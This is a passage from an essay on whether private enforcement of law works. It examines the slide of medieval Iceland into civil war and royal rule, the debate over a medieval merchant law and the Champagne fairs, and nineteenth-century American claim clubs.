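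By 1246 the struggle was mainly between Gizur in the south and Sturla's brother Thord in the north. Both were King Hákon's men, and they sailed to Norway to ask him to decide between them. In 1247 Hákon sent Thord home to bring the Icelanders under the crown, and kept Gizur in Norway. Three years later he recalled Thord, after a bishop complained that Thord was working only for himself. Hákon then divided the task among three agents, including Gizur. In 1253 Gizur's enemies burned down his farm, killing his wife and three of his sons. The first two districts submitted to the king in 1256. Hákon later made Gizur an earl, and in 1261 pressured him by giving one of his districts to a rival. Most of the country submitted in 1262 and the rest by 1264.

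Of the first section's four outcomes, Iceland went through two. It became a set of territorial lordships, and then a monopoly.

### The Norwegian crown came late

The great families rose before the king of Norway interfered, which suggests that he did not destroy the Icelandic system. There were regional lords by the 1190s, more than twenty years before Snorri became a royal vassal, and Jakobsson dates the king's decisive influence to 1247 and after. Snorri and Sturla had both invited the king in because they wanted his support against their rivals.

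The crown does help to explain how the struggle ended. By 1246 Iceland was close to having one ruler, and either Thord or Gizur might well have become its first king. King Hákon prevented this by calling his agents home or setting them against each other whenever one grew too strong.

In his 1979 article, Friedman suggested two other causes, the concentration of wealth and power in fewer hands and the foreign idea of kingship. The late arrival of the crown doesn't rule out the second, since the idea could have reached Iceland much earlier, and there is some evidence for it. Gizur Hallsson, Kolbein's grandfather and Gudmund's brother-in-law, had served as chamberlain at the Norwegian court. When Gudmund abolished the assembly, he presented himself as a strong man who could keep the peace better than the courts, which sounds rather like a king's argument for his own rule. But ambitious men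 hardly needed a foreign example to want their neighbours' chieftaincies, and the idea of kingship doesn't explain why they began to succeed in the 1180s.

The concentration of wealth is harder to separate from the concentration of power it is supposed to explain, since rich chieftains could gain power and powerful chieftains could take wealth. The other theories are attempts to explain what started this process.

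### The tithe and the limit on chieftaincies

In *The Decline and Fall of Private Law in Iceland*, the philosopher Roderick Long (1994) argues that Iceland's problem was that it was "not anarchistic enough", and he blames two legal restrictions. The first was the compulsory tithe. A chieftain who served his followers badly could lose them and their fees, but a church owner received the tithe however he behaved. In Long's account, families with churches used this safe income to buy other men's chieftaincies. The second was the limit on the number of chieftaincies, which protected existing chieftains from new competitors.

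The tithe seems to have brought church owners modest sums, although his theory predicts that it made them rich. *The Christianisation of Iceland* (Vésteinsson 1996) uses later land values to estimate the most that the church's quarter of the tithe could have brought in at eight churches in Dalir, a district in the west. The estimates range from 55 to 155 ells of woollen cloth a year. A milking cow was worth between 72 and 100 ells in about 1200, according to *Islandzka dziesięcina w świetle teorii grup interesu* (Gogłoza 2019). The church's quarter was therefore worth roughly half a cow to two cows a year, and the priest's quarter was worth the same. The 30 cows that Sturla of Hvamm accepted from Páll Sölvason were worth more than a decade of the church's quarter, even at the richest of these churches.

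The owners also had to maintain the building and support a priest. Some churches had become very rich by the thirteenth century, but Vésteinsson denies that the cause was owners turning tithes into land.

He thinks the tithe mattered more because it tied people to places. A farmer could change chieftains without moving, but the location of his farm determined which church he paid. Each church owner therefore had a fixed group of neighbours who came to him for services and paid him every year. An ambitious chieftain no longer had to win over farmers one by one, because if he gained a church owner's support, many of the neighbours would follow. This doesn't support Long's point about money, but it does support his point about exit, since the tithe was the first regular payment that a farmer could not easily take elsewhere.

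Vésteinsson also argues that the tithe at first probably increased the number of men who could claim local authority, since more farmers could afford a priest. A few overlords established themselves above these local leaders only later. His account can explain why some ninety years passed between the tithe and the northern lordships. Long's account can also explain this delay, because he expects the church owners to have built up their wealth slowly.

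Events in the south are a harder test for both accounts. Vésteinsson believes the Haukdælir, the family that supplied the first two bishops, already controlled their whole district in the eleventh century. If so, power had begun to concentrate there before the tithe could have had much effect. But the evidence for that century is poor, and the family was unusual in having the bishop's seat on its land.

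The limit on the number of chieftaincies cannot explain the timing by itself, because the usual account dates it to about 965. It may have made consolidation harder to reverse. Historians disagree about how real the limit was. Antonsson reports that Sigurðsson counts 50 to 60 chieftaincies until the middle of the eleventh century, while Gunnar Karlsson defends 36 to 39 for most of the period. Vésteinsson favours a third view, in which a goðorð (chieftaincy) was only a right to be represented at the Althing, and some men acted as chieftains without owning one. If he is right, the law did little to stop newcomers from offering protection.

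Long suggests that without the limit, the communes could have founded their own chieftaincies. A commune was a local association of at least 20 farmers that managed poor relief and insured its members against losses such as fires. It would have been a natural base for a new protector, but it would have needed enough armed men to resist the existing lords. Farmers did sometimes defy them. In 1255, the farmers of Skagafjörður opposed a chieftain who had captured their bishop, and he had to let the bishop go. But running a rival chieftaincy year after year would have been much harder than resisting a single act.

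### Who chose the tithe

No foreign ruler forced the tithe on the Icelanders, although Long presents it as an alien element in an otherwise healthy system. The idea did come from abroad, and its main supporter, Bishop Gizur Ísleifsson, had studied in Saxony. But Iceland had a working tithe before any other Nordic country, even though it had no king to demand one. When the king of Denmark tried to introduce a tithe in the 1080s, his subjects rebelled and killed him, and Gogłoza writes that the Danes only began to pay it in 1135.

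Only the chieftains and the bishops could vote in the Law Council, and the chieftains had reasons to approve the tithe. They exempted their chieftaincies from it, along with any property given to a church, even if the giver still controlled that property. They also expected to collect half the tithe paid to the churches they owned.

Gogłoza thinks this explains why the chieftains voted for the tithe, but not why farmers paid it. A chieftain needed other farmers' help to collect from an unwilling one. Gogłoza argues that farmers had their own reasons to support the tithe. The law already required them to take turns housing and feeding people with no relatives to support them. The poor's share of the tithe now helped households close to ruin, so their neighbours were less likely to have to take in the whole family. Farmers could also expect more regular church services. Gogłoza notes, though,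 that the fine for seriously undervaluing one's property was four times the standard fine, which may mean that many people tried to avoid paying.

The tithe was therefore largely the chieftains' own choice, which weakens Long's defence of the system. Iceland's enforcers met every year to make law together, and they used that power to vote themselves an income that didn't depend on pleasing their followers. This looks like the collusion Cowen feared, but unlike with an ordinary cartel, many of the people who paid probably thought they were getting something useful.

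### Selling law and religion together

The economist Birgir Sólvason (1991), in *Ordered Anarchy, State and Rent-Seeking*, also attributes the tithe to the chieftains, but he treats it as one step in a longer change. He argues that Icelanders at first cooperated because they expected to need one another again. As the population grew, chieftains gained a stronger position as arbitrators and church owners. They began to sell legal and religious services together, so a farmer who wanted one had to take the other from the same chieftain. This gave each chieftain a local monopoly, which Sólvason calls a "minimal state". These small states then fought for land, people, chieftaincies and churches until only a few were left.

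This is close to Nozick's prediction, although religion plays a part that Nozick didn't consider. It fits the middle of the twelfth century well, when many chieftains were priests, but it fits the end of the century less well. After 1190 a man had to choose between being a priest and being a chieftain, yet consolidation sped up. The ban did not completely separate the two services, because a chieftain who was not a priest could still own a church and hire somebody to run it. But if selling them together had been the main source of power, the families that stayed closest to the Church should have done best in the struggle.

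Vésteinsson finds that the families fighting for control of the country had mostly stopped producing priests by the end of the twelfth century. Many less powerful families were still headed by priests and concentrated on ruling small areas, sometimes no larger than a single commune. These families did well in the long run, and some prospered in the king's administration. So Sólvason's theory may explain how local monopolies formed, but it explains less about who won the wars between them.

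### Land, luxury and the need for overwhelming force

*Chiefly Consumption in Commonwealth Iceland*, by the anthropologist Paul Durrenberger, starts with the division between landowners and people without land. Slaves produced little more than they consumed, so the early settlers gained little by owning more land than they needed. By about 1000, some families had too little land to live on and began to work for wages. Landowners didn't have to feed these workers all year, which made bigger farms profitable. But no state protected property, so a man could keep only what he and his allies could defend. As landowners expanded, their claims clashed more often.

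Durrenberger argues that each chieftain then needed overwhelming force, so no stable balance among them was possible. In his view, a chieftain who did not expand would lose his followers to one who did. Durrenberger thus assumes that force was highly decisive, in the sense used earlier.

Chieftains attracted followers with feasts, gifts and fine clothes, and they needed imported grain, timber and weapons. They paid for imports mostly with wool. Near the end of the twelfth century, Icelandic wool lost much of its value in Europe and Norwegian traders came less often. The chieftains were competing harder just as the goods they competed with became scarce. When they accepted the king in 1262, they asked him to send trading ships.

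This account explains why the winners kept fighting, which church income does not. The process should have started around 1000, but Vésteinsson points out that there is no evidence about land ownership before the last decades of the twelfth century, so Iceland may always have had large estates and many tenants. The fall in the price of wool is easier to date. It coincides with the first regional lordships and may have made an existing struggle more desperate.

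### Lords without a legal title

Jakobsson gives the Church a larger role than its income would suggest. In the eleventh century, a chieftain's power depended on his personal hold over his followers. The Church then introduced bishops with dioceses and priests with parishes, which gave Icelanders an example of authority over a territory. The ban of 1190 also forced leading families to choose between a religious and a political career. In *The Process of State-Formation in Medieval Iceland* (2009), he says that the Church wanted peace, but by separating the two kinds of power it unintentionally made some families much stronger than others.

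The order of events supports his view for the west, where the Sturlungs gained when two rival families withdrew. In Skagafjörður, though, Kolbein had become lord a few years before the ban, so the ban may have sped up the change there but cannot have started it.

Jakobsson also has a good explanation for why the great families went to war. A regional lord controlled several chieftaincies on behalf of their lawful owners. The law had no office of regional lord, so it had no settled way to pass on a lordship or decide between two claimants. Most of the lords were related by blood or marriage, so many had claims to the same lands. Snorri and his brother Thord, for instance, spent years fighting their nephew, mostly through allies, over a chieftaincy that had belonged to the family.

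Icelandic chieftains had arbitrated for generations, much as Caplan and Stringham would expect. An award of cattle could settle a wounding or a killing, but hardly a dispute over who should rule a district, because the loser would be weaker in every later dispute. The chieftains kept using arbitration, and even the final appeal to Hákon was a request for a powerful man to judge between two others, but Hákon wanted to rule Iceland himself.

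Several of these causes could have worked together. The tithe and the parish made it easier to control a territory, the limit on chieftaincies discouraged newcomers, and the lack of any legal title made the new lordships worth fighting over. Apart from the archbishop's ban and the trade slump, all the causes came from inside Iceland or from Icelanders' own choices.

### How many people the civil war killed

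Friedman estimated how violent the civil war was from a figure of about 350 people killed over 52 years in a population of around 70,000. That is 6.7 deaths a year, or 9.6 per 100,000 people. The American homicide rate in the 1970s was between about 8 and 10 per 100,000, so the period that Icelanders remembered as unbearably violent had roughly the same rate of killing as the United States in that decade. If Iceland's population was only 60,000, its rate rises to 11.2, which makes little difference to the comparison.

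The calculation is a useful correction to the idea that Iceland collapsed into general slaughter. It even understates the contrast in one respect, since American hospitals saved many wounded people who would have died in the thirteenth century. But it has several weaknesses as a measure of how well private enforcement worked:

- The count depends on sagas about the quarrels of great men. It probably misses some killings of poor people and many that had nothing to do with the war.
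- An average over 52 years hides the worst ones. Jakobsson describes the fighting as vicious from 1235 onwards. If half the deaths fell within ten years, the rate in that decade was 25 per 100,000.
- People suffered in ways that don't appear in a count of the dead. When the sons of a murdered chieftain attacked Sturla Sighvatsson's farm and found him away, they killed or maimed women and men who were less able to fight.
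- Farmers paid for the war. They had to feed their lord's followers, leave their own work to fight for him, and pay new tolls in sheep and cheese. Durrenberger adds that a farmer could lose his land whenever the chieftains changed sides, and that in the end it was as dangerous to support a chieftain as to refuse.

Long goes further than Friedman and infers that Iceland before the war must have been less violent than modern America. That is possible, but nobody has a count of killings for the earlier period. Death rates also don't measure how much violence disrupts daily life. An American in the 1970s could usually stay on his farm while the police looked for a murderer. In Iceland, Jakobsson thinks, constant harassment of farmers and pitched battles made a king look like the only guarantee of peace. Icelanders may have been right to want one even if few people were being killed.

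It is also unclear how freely the Icelanders chose the king. Sólvason describes the submission as a voluntary choice by the farmers. Jakobsson describes considerable royal pressure and suggests that Gizur was reluctant even to mention the king's taxes to the farmers. After Iceland submitted, the crown gave the leading offices to local magnates, some of whom had opposed it. But the law changed greatly. Antonsson writes that new codes in the 1270s and 1281 almost entirely banned private lawsuits and feuds, and royal officials took over the punishment of offenders.

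### Two and a half centuries against eighty years

Defenders of private law point out that the system lasted a long time. Iceland had many chieftains and no ruler from about 930 to the 1180s, which Long notes is longer than the United States has existed. The decline from the first northern lordships to the submission took only about 80 years. Few theories of inevitable monopoly would have predicted such a long delay before the decline began, and Nozick's argument does not explain it.

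The early part of this record is uncertain, however, because the law books and sagas were written much later. *Voru goðorð arfgeng fyrir 1100?* ("Were chieftaincies hereditary before 1100?", 2022) argues that they probably were not. On this view, families of strong chieftains began to emerge only around 1100 and would have coexisted for about 80 years before the first regional lordships. The earlier centuries may have been quiet only because nobody had yet gathered enough power to threaten the rest.

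Historians also disagree about when the decline began. Sigurðsson sees the civil war as the last and fastest stage of a trend that started in the eleventh century. Karlsson thinks the number of chieftaincies was more stable, which suggests a later and sharper break. If Sigurðsson is right, power was slowly concentrating in fewer hands for much of the period that Friedman and Long count as a success.

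Even with these doubts, many armed chieftains lived under one law for several generations without any of them conquering the others. That is too long to be an accident, and it shows that such an order need not collapse at once. But Iceland had no way to recover once power became concentrated. After Gudmund took control of the two chieftaincies in Eyjafjörður in 1190, a single lord always held both. Farmers did not restore competition by moving their support elsewhere, and no newcomer separated the two chieftaincies.

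## Whether medieval merchants enforced their own law

The merchants of medieval Europe are the other famous example in this debate. Icelandic chieftains commanded armed men and eventually turned them on one another, but traders from many countries are usually said to have kept a common law for centuries although none of them could force anyone to obey it.

### The strong account

Benson (2010), in *It Takes Two Invisible Hands to Make a Market*, describes the law merchant, a body of customary law that merchants made, adjudicated and enforced privately. He thinks such law develops wherever commerce does, and he sees the medieval practices repeated in colonial America and, more recently, in Eastern Europe and East Asia.

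Leeson tells a similar story. In the eleventh century, growing towns produced a new class of traders who did business far from home, at fairs where languages and local laws differed. They built common rules from their own customs and some ideas from Roman law. At the fairs they judged one another's disputes in "dusty feet" courts, named after the travellers' shoes. The judges were merchants who understood the trade and decided quickly, and neither side had to plead in the other's home court. If a trader ignored a judgment, he lost his reputation and other merchants stopped dealing with him.

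Among hundreds of traders who come and go, though, the next merchant usually won't have heard what happened to the last one.

### A judge who only keeps records

Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, ask how a judge who cannot seize anything could keep travelling merchants honest. In their model, pairs of traders play a prisoner's dilemma. The first number in each cell is the first trader's profit:

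| | Second trader is honest | Second trader cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **First trader is honest** | 1, 1 | −β, α |
| **First trader cheats** | α, −β | 0, 0 |

Here α is greater than 1, and an honest partner loses more than the cheat gains. Traders never meet the same partner twice and know nothing about other people's trades. A cheat therefore has nothing to fear from his next partner, and everybody cheats. If every trader knew every other trader's record, boycotts alone could keep them honest, so what the traders lack is information. A judge supplies it in six steps:

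1. Before trading, each merchant may pay a fee, Q, to ask whether his partner has any unpaid judgments.
2. The two merchants trade, honestly or otherwise.
3. A merchant whose partner cheated him may appeal to the judge at a cost, C, but only if he paid for a query first.
4. If the complaint is true, the judge awards him damages, J.
5. The cheat decides whether to pay. Paying costs him f(J), which can be more than J because some value may disappear in the transfer.
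6. The judge records any unpaid judgment and reports it to anyone who asks.

Merchants then refuse to trade with anyone who has an unpaid judgment. The rule in step 3 stops them from leaving the checking to others, because a merchant who skips the query cannot appeal, and his partner will cheat him.

Let *d* again be the weight a trader puts on his next trade compared with this one. The system holds together if

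(1 − Q)*d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ f(J) ≥ the larger of α − 1 and f(C).

An award against a cheat must cost him at least what he gained by cheating, and it must repay the victim for the trouble of appealing. If it costs him more than all future trade is worth to a merchant in good standing, he will refuse to pay and never come back.

Milgrom and colleagues give an example in which cheating is very tempting. An honest trade earns 1, cheating earns 7, a query costs 1/3, an appeal costs 3, and half of whatever the cheat pays is lost before it reaches the victim. Cheating earns him an extra 6, so the award must cost him 6. The victim receives 3, which just covers his appeal. If *d* is 0.9, future trade is also worth 6, so the cheat is willing to pay and has gained nothing by cheating. But if *d* is 0.8, future trade is worth only about 2.7, and he will take his 7 and leave.

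This judge can't use force, and he needs very little information. Almendares (2025), in *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, stresses that merchants only have to be adequately informed. They need to know whether a partner has an unpaid judgment against him, not his whole history, and the partner can clear his name by paying it.

A dishonest judge could threaten to report a false judgment against an honest trader unless the trader bribed him. In the model, traders refuse because anyone who pays once expects the judge to demand more every time, and the judge then loses his fee. But with the numbers above and *d* at 0.9, a trader would do slightly better to pay a small bribe, cheat his partner and leave for good. Milgrom and colleagues think the hardest problem would be stopping a real cheat from paying the judge to hide his record, and they don't solve it.

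They also admit that their model has only one trading centre. With several, a merchant could cheat at a small fair and return to a big one with his reputation intact, so they expect the big fair to have an advantage. Reputation systems may therefore tend towards a single register, even without weapons, for much the same reason that Cowen expected protection agencies to form a single network.

Milgrom and colleagues base their model partly on the fairs of Champagne, in what is now north-eastern France, where the authorities controlled who came in and locked up merchants they caught cheating. The paper treats the controlled entrance as a substitute for the query, since anyone inside must have paid what he owed. But enforcement at the real fairs still involved weapons, and somebody had to employ the guards and jailers.

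### The abbot's court at St Ives

At the fair of St Ives, in Huntingdonshire, that person was an abbot. St Ives was a small village, but its fair was one of the largest in England and drew merchants from as far away as Italy. *The ‘Law Merchant’ and the Fair Court of St. Ives* (Sachs, 2002) uses the court's annual rolls, fourteen of which survive from between 1270 and 1324. No other English fair of the period left such full records.

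The fair and its court belonged to the abbot of Ramsey under a 1110 grant from King Henry I. The abbot or his representatives appointed the steward, bailiffs and clerks, and the fines went into his treasury. Unfree men who owed him services worked as watchmen and constables. When a defendant failed to appear, the abbot's men seized his goods, and they took some of those who lost their cases to jail.

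Traders knew who was entitled to use force. In 1293 one of them sued a servant for trying to seize his goods, arguing that only the abbot and his bailiffs could seize goods during the fair.

Merchants helped judge cases, but Sachs points out that unfree villagers did the same in ordinary manor courts, so this is poor evidence that merchants governed themselves. The court's procedure was also less flexible than the strong account suggests. In another case from 1293, a man acting for a London cloth merchant sued William Martin for £11. Two days into the case, Martin produced a document in which the merchant supposedly confirmed payment. It was almost certainly a forgery, since the merchant lived sixty miles away and Martin had not shown it at the first hearing. But the court followed a rule that nobody could challenge another person's deed, so it let Martin go and fined the plaintiff for making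 a false claim.

Sachs (2012), in *Conflict Resolution at a Medieval English Fair*, notes that merchants often sued in fair courts that heard all kinds of disputes and kept formal procedures and traditional methods of proof. The court rolls show that a landlord's officers enforced the results. Disputes that merchants settled informally went unrecorded, so the rolls can't show how many there were.

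At St Ives the phrase "law merchant" meant a mixture of local custom and common ideas of fair dealing. Sachs finds no sign that the people in court thought they belonged to a wider legal tradition. He accepts that merchants everywhere may have wanted similar things and that local customs may have become more alike for that reason.

### One law or many

In *The Myth of the Customary Law Merchant* (2012), Emily Kadens doubts that a uniform merchant custom could have existed. She argues that custom usually changed when people carried it from one place to another, and that the most widespread commercial rules came from contracts and statutes. Merchants could manage without a shared law because they hired brokers and other go-betweens.

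Kadens (2015), in *The Medieval Law Merchant*, tests the theory against how people traded. English wool merchants used one measure of weight in England and another in Calais. Contracts made in Ypres, a Flemish cloth town, often specified that Ypres law applied. Some practices were common across Europe, such as shaking hands or sharing a drink to seal a bargain, but non-merchants did these things too.

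Medieval sea laws differed on what a cargo's owner owed for transport when a voyage was cut short, though advocates often cite the law of the sea as the clearest example of a uniform custom. Cordes (2003), in *The search for a medieval Lex mercatoria*, describes a later English dispute over the *Sarah*, which French pirates captured in 1756, 17 days into a voyage that should have taken about 21. An English privateer recaptured her and received half the value of the cargo. The judge, Lord Mansfield, allowed the shipowners 17/21 of the transport charge for the remaining half, and said that every maritime code since antiquity would have done the same. Yet Kadens reports that the law of medieval Lübeck contained two different rules for goods saved from a wreck, one granting half the charge and the other all of it. The statutes of the Hanseatic League, an alliance of northern trading towns that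 included Lübeck, contained a third rule, which depended on how far the ship had got.

The name "law merchant" is misleading too. Cordes traces it to English texts of about 1280 to 1290, where it refers to quicker trials and easier methods of proof for merchants. One of these texts calls the common law the mother of the law merchant. The idea that the law merchant was a complete law of trade, the same in all countries, became important only in the seventeenth century, when merchants and lawyers argued about which English courts should hear commercial cases.

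Lords and towns regulated trade closely. They set opening hours, inspected goods and ran the public scales, and some fixed prices. Kadens describes a Flemish town where cloth buyers had to visit the stalls in order and start the next year where they had left off. Such rules left merchants fewer questions to settle by custom.

Some merchants had their own judges. In the thirteenth century, Flemish guilds forbade their members to use the English courts when they traded at English fairs. Members elected a judge to settle quarrels between them, and the guild pressed outsiders to settle as well. But each guild followed its own town's customs rather than a law shared by all merchants.

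The milder versions of the theory claim only that merchant law was largely customary and much the same everywhere. Dyble (2025), in *The Twentieth-Century Origins of the Medieval Lex Mercatoria Thesis*, thinks these versions treat a long process as a finished body of law. Merchants' practices gradually supplied principles to the law of many places, but this doesn't mean that a separate merchant law existed at any particular time.

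### The counts of Champagne

The Champagne fairs matter most to the argument because they inspired the model. Merchants held six fairs a year in four towns, for about six weeks each, so the market was open almost continuously. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011) conclude in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* that the supposedly private judges were public officials. The counts of Champagne were appointing fair-wardens by the 1170s, and by the 1260s the wardens could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. A merchant who lost could appeal to the count's higher court and, after Champagne passed to the French crown in 1285, to the royal high court in Paris.

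The counts also protected merchants on the road. When a French nobleman robbed moneychangers on their way to a fair in 1148, Count Thibault demanded compensation from the regent of France, because such an injury "tends to nothing less than the ruin of my fairs". The next year another nobleman seized merchants' goods, and the count offered to help the regent march against him. In 1242–3, men from Piacenza kidnapped and robbed merchants in Italy who were travelling to the fairs. The count threatened to ban every Piacenzan merchant unless the victims received compensation.

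This last threat is the boycott from the strong account, except that a prince ordered it against a whole city. The wardens also banned individual traders who had not paid their debts, much as the model predicts. Kadens plays down these bans because they became regular only in the 1260s and 1270s, when she thinks the fairs had already declined as markets for goods. Edwards and Ogilvie make a good case for a later decline. The tax yield of five of the fairs rose from about 5,800 livres in around 1275 to nearly 8,400 in 1296. If they are right, the bans coincided with the fairs' best years and may well have helped. But the wardens could also jail debtors and take their goods, so we cannot tell from the fairs how well exclusion would have worked by itself.

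Judges in Champagne did compete with one another. A foreign merchant could often choose between the count's officials and a town court, which depended on its fees. At the autumn fair in Provins, a priory had jurisdiction for the first seven days. Its court was known for quick decisions and low charges, and it usually sat until midnight on the last day to get through its cases. Edwards and Ogilvie think this rivalry gave the courts a reason to judge fairly.

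This arrangement lasted for generations, which partly contradicts Zdybel's claim that a single enforcer cannot coexist for long with competing interpretations of the law. But the count had granted the towns and the priory their powers, and litigants could appeal from the town courts to his court. Judges can evidently compete for cases under one ruler without fighting, but the ruler's presence is a large part of the reason.

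### Leeson's reply

In *One More Time With Feeling*, Leeson argues that the evidence contradicts three objections: that medieval trade was too small to matter, that private settlement always takes place in the shadow of the state, and that the law merchant is a myth.

He is probably right about the size of trade, at least for the thirteenth century, when Champagne was the hub of European commerce. The historians' case doesn't depend on that objection. The small number of great merchants is a bigger problem for the model. Kadens mentions a document of 1277 that is supposed to list all the Ypres merchants who attended the Champagne fairs, and it has eleven names. Traders in such small groups could probably keep track of one another by word of mouth, so they would have had less need of a judge to tell them who was honest.

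Leeson's answer about the state is partly right. He points out that rulers in the eleventh and twelfth centuries could hardly reach a trader who had gone home, and were often unwilling to hear cases about contracts made abroad. A merchant who had left Champagne was beyond the wardens' reach, but creditors could ask their own cities for help. Edwards and Ogilvie describe Florentine merchants who recovered a debt from the fairs in 1292 by getting Florence to put pressure on the Venetian debtor's home court. This could be slow, and a dispute over one debt from the Provins fair of 1213 ended only in 1230. Leeson's point is strongest for the period before 1150, when public courts had a shorter reach. Kadens replies that most trade then was small and simple. In northern Europe, buyers and sellers usually exchanged goods on the spot, so there were few promises to enforce.

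The law merchant, in the sense of a uniform law that merchants made, judged and enforced across Europe, very probably never existed. But elected guild judges did exist, and merchants helped develop legal practices such as letting an agent act for his employer. The model of Milgrom and colleagues also still holds as theory, because it doesn't require a universal code, only that traders agree on what counts as cheating and trust whoever keeps the record.

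The broader dispute is whether private institutions can replace public ones at all. Ogilvie and Carus (2014) surveyed the historical examples economists use most often, including merchant guilds and the Champagne fairs, and concluded that these examples don't support the idea.

### From merchants to blockchains

Some scholars sympathetic to private ordering have moved away from the claim that merchants did without the state. Murtazashvili, Palida and Madison (2026), in *The past, present, and future of polycentric legal order*, compare the law merchant with blockchains, which are shared transaction records kept on many computers and very hard to alter. A blockchain can run a "smart contract", a program that carries out an agreement automatically. Medieval merchants relied on flexible norms and people to interpret them, whereas a smart contract is meant to settle everything in advance. Murtazashvili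 and colleagues describe both as polycentric and argue that their importance depends on how they interact with governments.

This claim is much weaker than Benson's and easier to defend. A smart contract can release a payment as soon as certain conditions are met, but it cannot make a supplier deliver what he promised, so a disappointed buyer may still have to go to court.

Almendares contrasts the 1990 model with Bitcoin, where anyone can look up every transaction ever made. That is far more information than traders need to punish cheats, but a list of payments doesn't show who broke a promise. If the parties disagree, somebody has to decide, and many people who use blockchains hoped to avoid relying on a central judge.

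### Unarmed traders and armed rulers

The merchants' history is useful evidence about reputation as a sanction. It has some bearing on Friedman's argument that clients and arbitrators would desert a protective agency that defied verdicts, since few agencies would ignore a threat to their business.

The history of medieval merchants offers hardly any evidence about armed rivals. The victims of the 1148 robbery needed a count's help because a boycott by moneychangers would hardly have frightened the nobleman who robbed them. Princes, abbots and cities had the soldiers and jails, and most of them ruled their own territory. No two of them were selling protection to the same merchant in the same place, as Tannahelp and Dawn would.

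Rulers did compete for merchants in another way, since a trader who disliked one fair could go elsewhere. The counts of Champagne grew rich from their fairs, so they had good reason to treat foreigners well. This fits Thompson's finding that people do better when they can flee from one ruler to another.

King Philip IV of France took over Champagne in 1285. In 1291 he arrested Italian merchants and released them only when they agreed to pay him large sums. In January 1297, during a conflict with Flanders, his officials arrested the Flemish merchants at one of the fairs and sold their goods. According to Edwards and Ogilvie, the tax yield of the five fairs fell from nearly 8,400 livres in 1296 to about 3,300 two years later and under 1,800 by around 1310. Much of the trade moved to Bruges and some of it to London. The king lost a great deal of money when the merchants left, but the arrests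 were not the Italians' only reason to stay away, because in 1303 he also banned exports of wool and undyed cloth.

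## Claim clubs and mining camps on the American frontier

King Philip's officials could arrest merchants at the Champagne fairs because the crown already controlled the area. In the nineteenth-century American West, settlers and miners often arrived before any official who could control them, so they organised their own protection.

The economists Terry Anderson and Peter Hill used the American West to test Friedman's theory. Their paper "An American Experiment in Anarcho-Capitalism" (1979), which Mises Daily reprints as *The Not So Wild, Wild West*, covers wagon trains, cattlemen's associations, claim clubs and mining camps between 1830 and 1900. From *The Machinery of Freedom* they take the predictions that private agencies would keep order, prefer arbitration to fighting and offer different rules to suit different people, and that no giant criminal organisation would take over. They conclude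 that these predictions largely held in the West.

Anderson and Hill admit that government agencies "were always lurking in the background". They also study only the order that white settlers kept among themselves, which is a large exclusion because the settlers were dividing up land that Native Americans had lost. They attribute the long conflict with Native Americans to the lack of any shared idea of who owned what.

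### On the trail and on the range

Emigrants bound for California crossed a region without courts or police. Many of their companies adopted a constitution a few days into the journey, once they had left US jurisdiction. The Green and Jersey County Company chose a captain and an officer of the guard, provided for jury trials and punished members who neglected guard duty. The eight members of the Boone County Company split into groups of five and three, and quarrelled over $75 because a passenger had taken his two mules and a horse to the smaller group. Each side picked an arbitrator, those two picked a third, and the panel decided that the smaller group owed nothing.

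Many emigrants travelled in a "mess", a small group that shared food, oxen and work. Someone who fell out with his mess could usually join another, so leaving was easier than in most frontier cases. But these companies lasted only for the journey, and Anderson and Hill accept that this left little time to organise a takeover.

Ranchers had more to fight over. At first, a cattleman who found a valley occupied looked elsewhere. As land became scarce, owners formed associations, wrote rules and, from as early as 1868, hired stock detectives to deal with thieves. Some of these detectives were professional gunmen who worked for whoever paid best. Anderson and Hill found no record of gunmen forming an agency that preyed on the people it was meant to protect. This is only partly reassuring, because power could still become concentrated among the ranchers who employed them.

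### How a claim club worked

The federal government surveyed public land, auctioned it for at least $1.25 an acre and sold what was left at that price. Many settlers built cabins and ploughed fields before the auction, and federal law treated them as trespassers. In Nebraska in 1854, nobody could make a legal claim until the government had surveyed the land and opened a land office, according to History Nebraska's *Bellevue Settlers Club (Bellevue, Neb.)*.

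A claim club was an association of settlers who defended each other's claims until they could get legal title. *History of Public Land Law Development* says the best-known club was the one in Johnson County, Iowa, which dates from 1839. A member could hold up to 480 acres. He had to mark out his claim, improve it by a certain amount and record any sale in the club's books. Anderson and Hill add that members elected two marshals to enforce the rules and seven judges, any five of whom could hear a dispute. Both sides had to deposit money for the costs, and the judges could rule against anyone who refused. Members also promised not to associate or trade with people who ignored settlers' claims.

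The club did its most important work at the auction. When officials opened the sale at Burlington, Iowa, in the late 1830s, they read out a law that set severe punishment for anyone who combined with others to intimidate bidders. According to *History of Public Land Law Development*, the settlers smiled in contempt. The club's bidder stood beside the auctioneer, and every registered tract whose claimant could pay went for $1.25 an acre. Buyers competed for just 11 tracts, none claimed by a settler, and bid up to $2.86 an acre. At that price, a 160-acre farm would have cost $458 instead of $200.

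This was a buyers' cartel run by the same organisation that protected its members' property, the combination Cowen warned about. Caplan and Stringham expect price-fixing to fail because each member gains by cheating. But a settler who cheated here would have had to bid aloud for a neighbour's farm, in front of a crowd that could then bid for his. The federal treasury and outside buyers lost out, though the settlers could reasonably feel that they had created much of the land's value themselves.

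### Settlers who were also speculators

The historian Benjamin Shambaugh made the clubs famous around 1900 as examples of frontier democracy, and estimated that territorial Iowa had more than 100 of them. In 1958 Allan Bogue could confirm only 26. He also compared the three surviving club registers, man by man, with county land records. Robert Swierenga summarises the results in his introduction to Richards and Swierenga's *The Fort Dodge Claim Club, 1855-1856*. Members claimed more than the 160 acres that federal law allowed, traded claims freely and often never bought the land from the government. Bogue concluded that speculators often used the clubs to make latecomers pay for land that was legally open to them.

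At Fort Dodge, 255 members registered more than 83,000 acres, or about 320 acres each. They had to make improvements worth $10 a month, but they didn't have to live on the land, and local agents registered claims for people who lived elsewhere. Fifty-eight members sold all or part of their claims before the government sale. Only 68 bought any of the land they had claimed.

These numbers don't show that the other members never meant to farm. *Cash Sales, 1820-1840*, a chapter of the same land history, suggests that most settlers wanted to speculate a little on the side. Some clubs tried to keep speculators out, but club rules could protect a land agent's empty field as well as a family's cabin.

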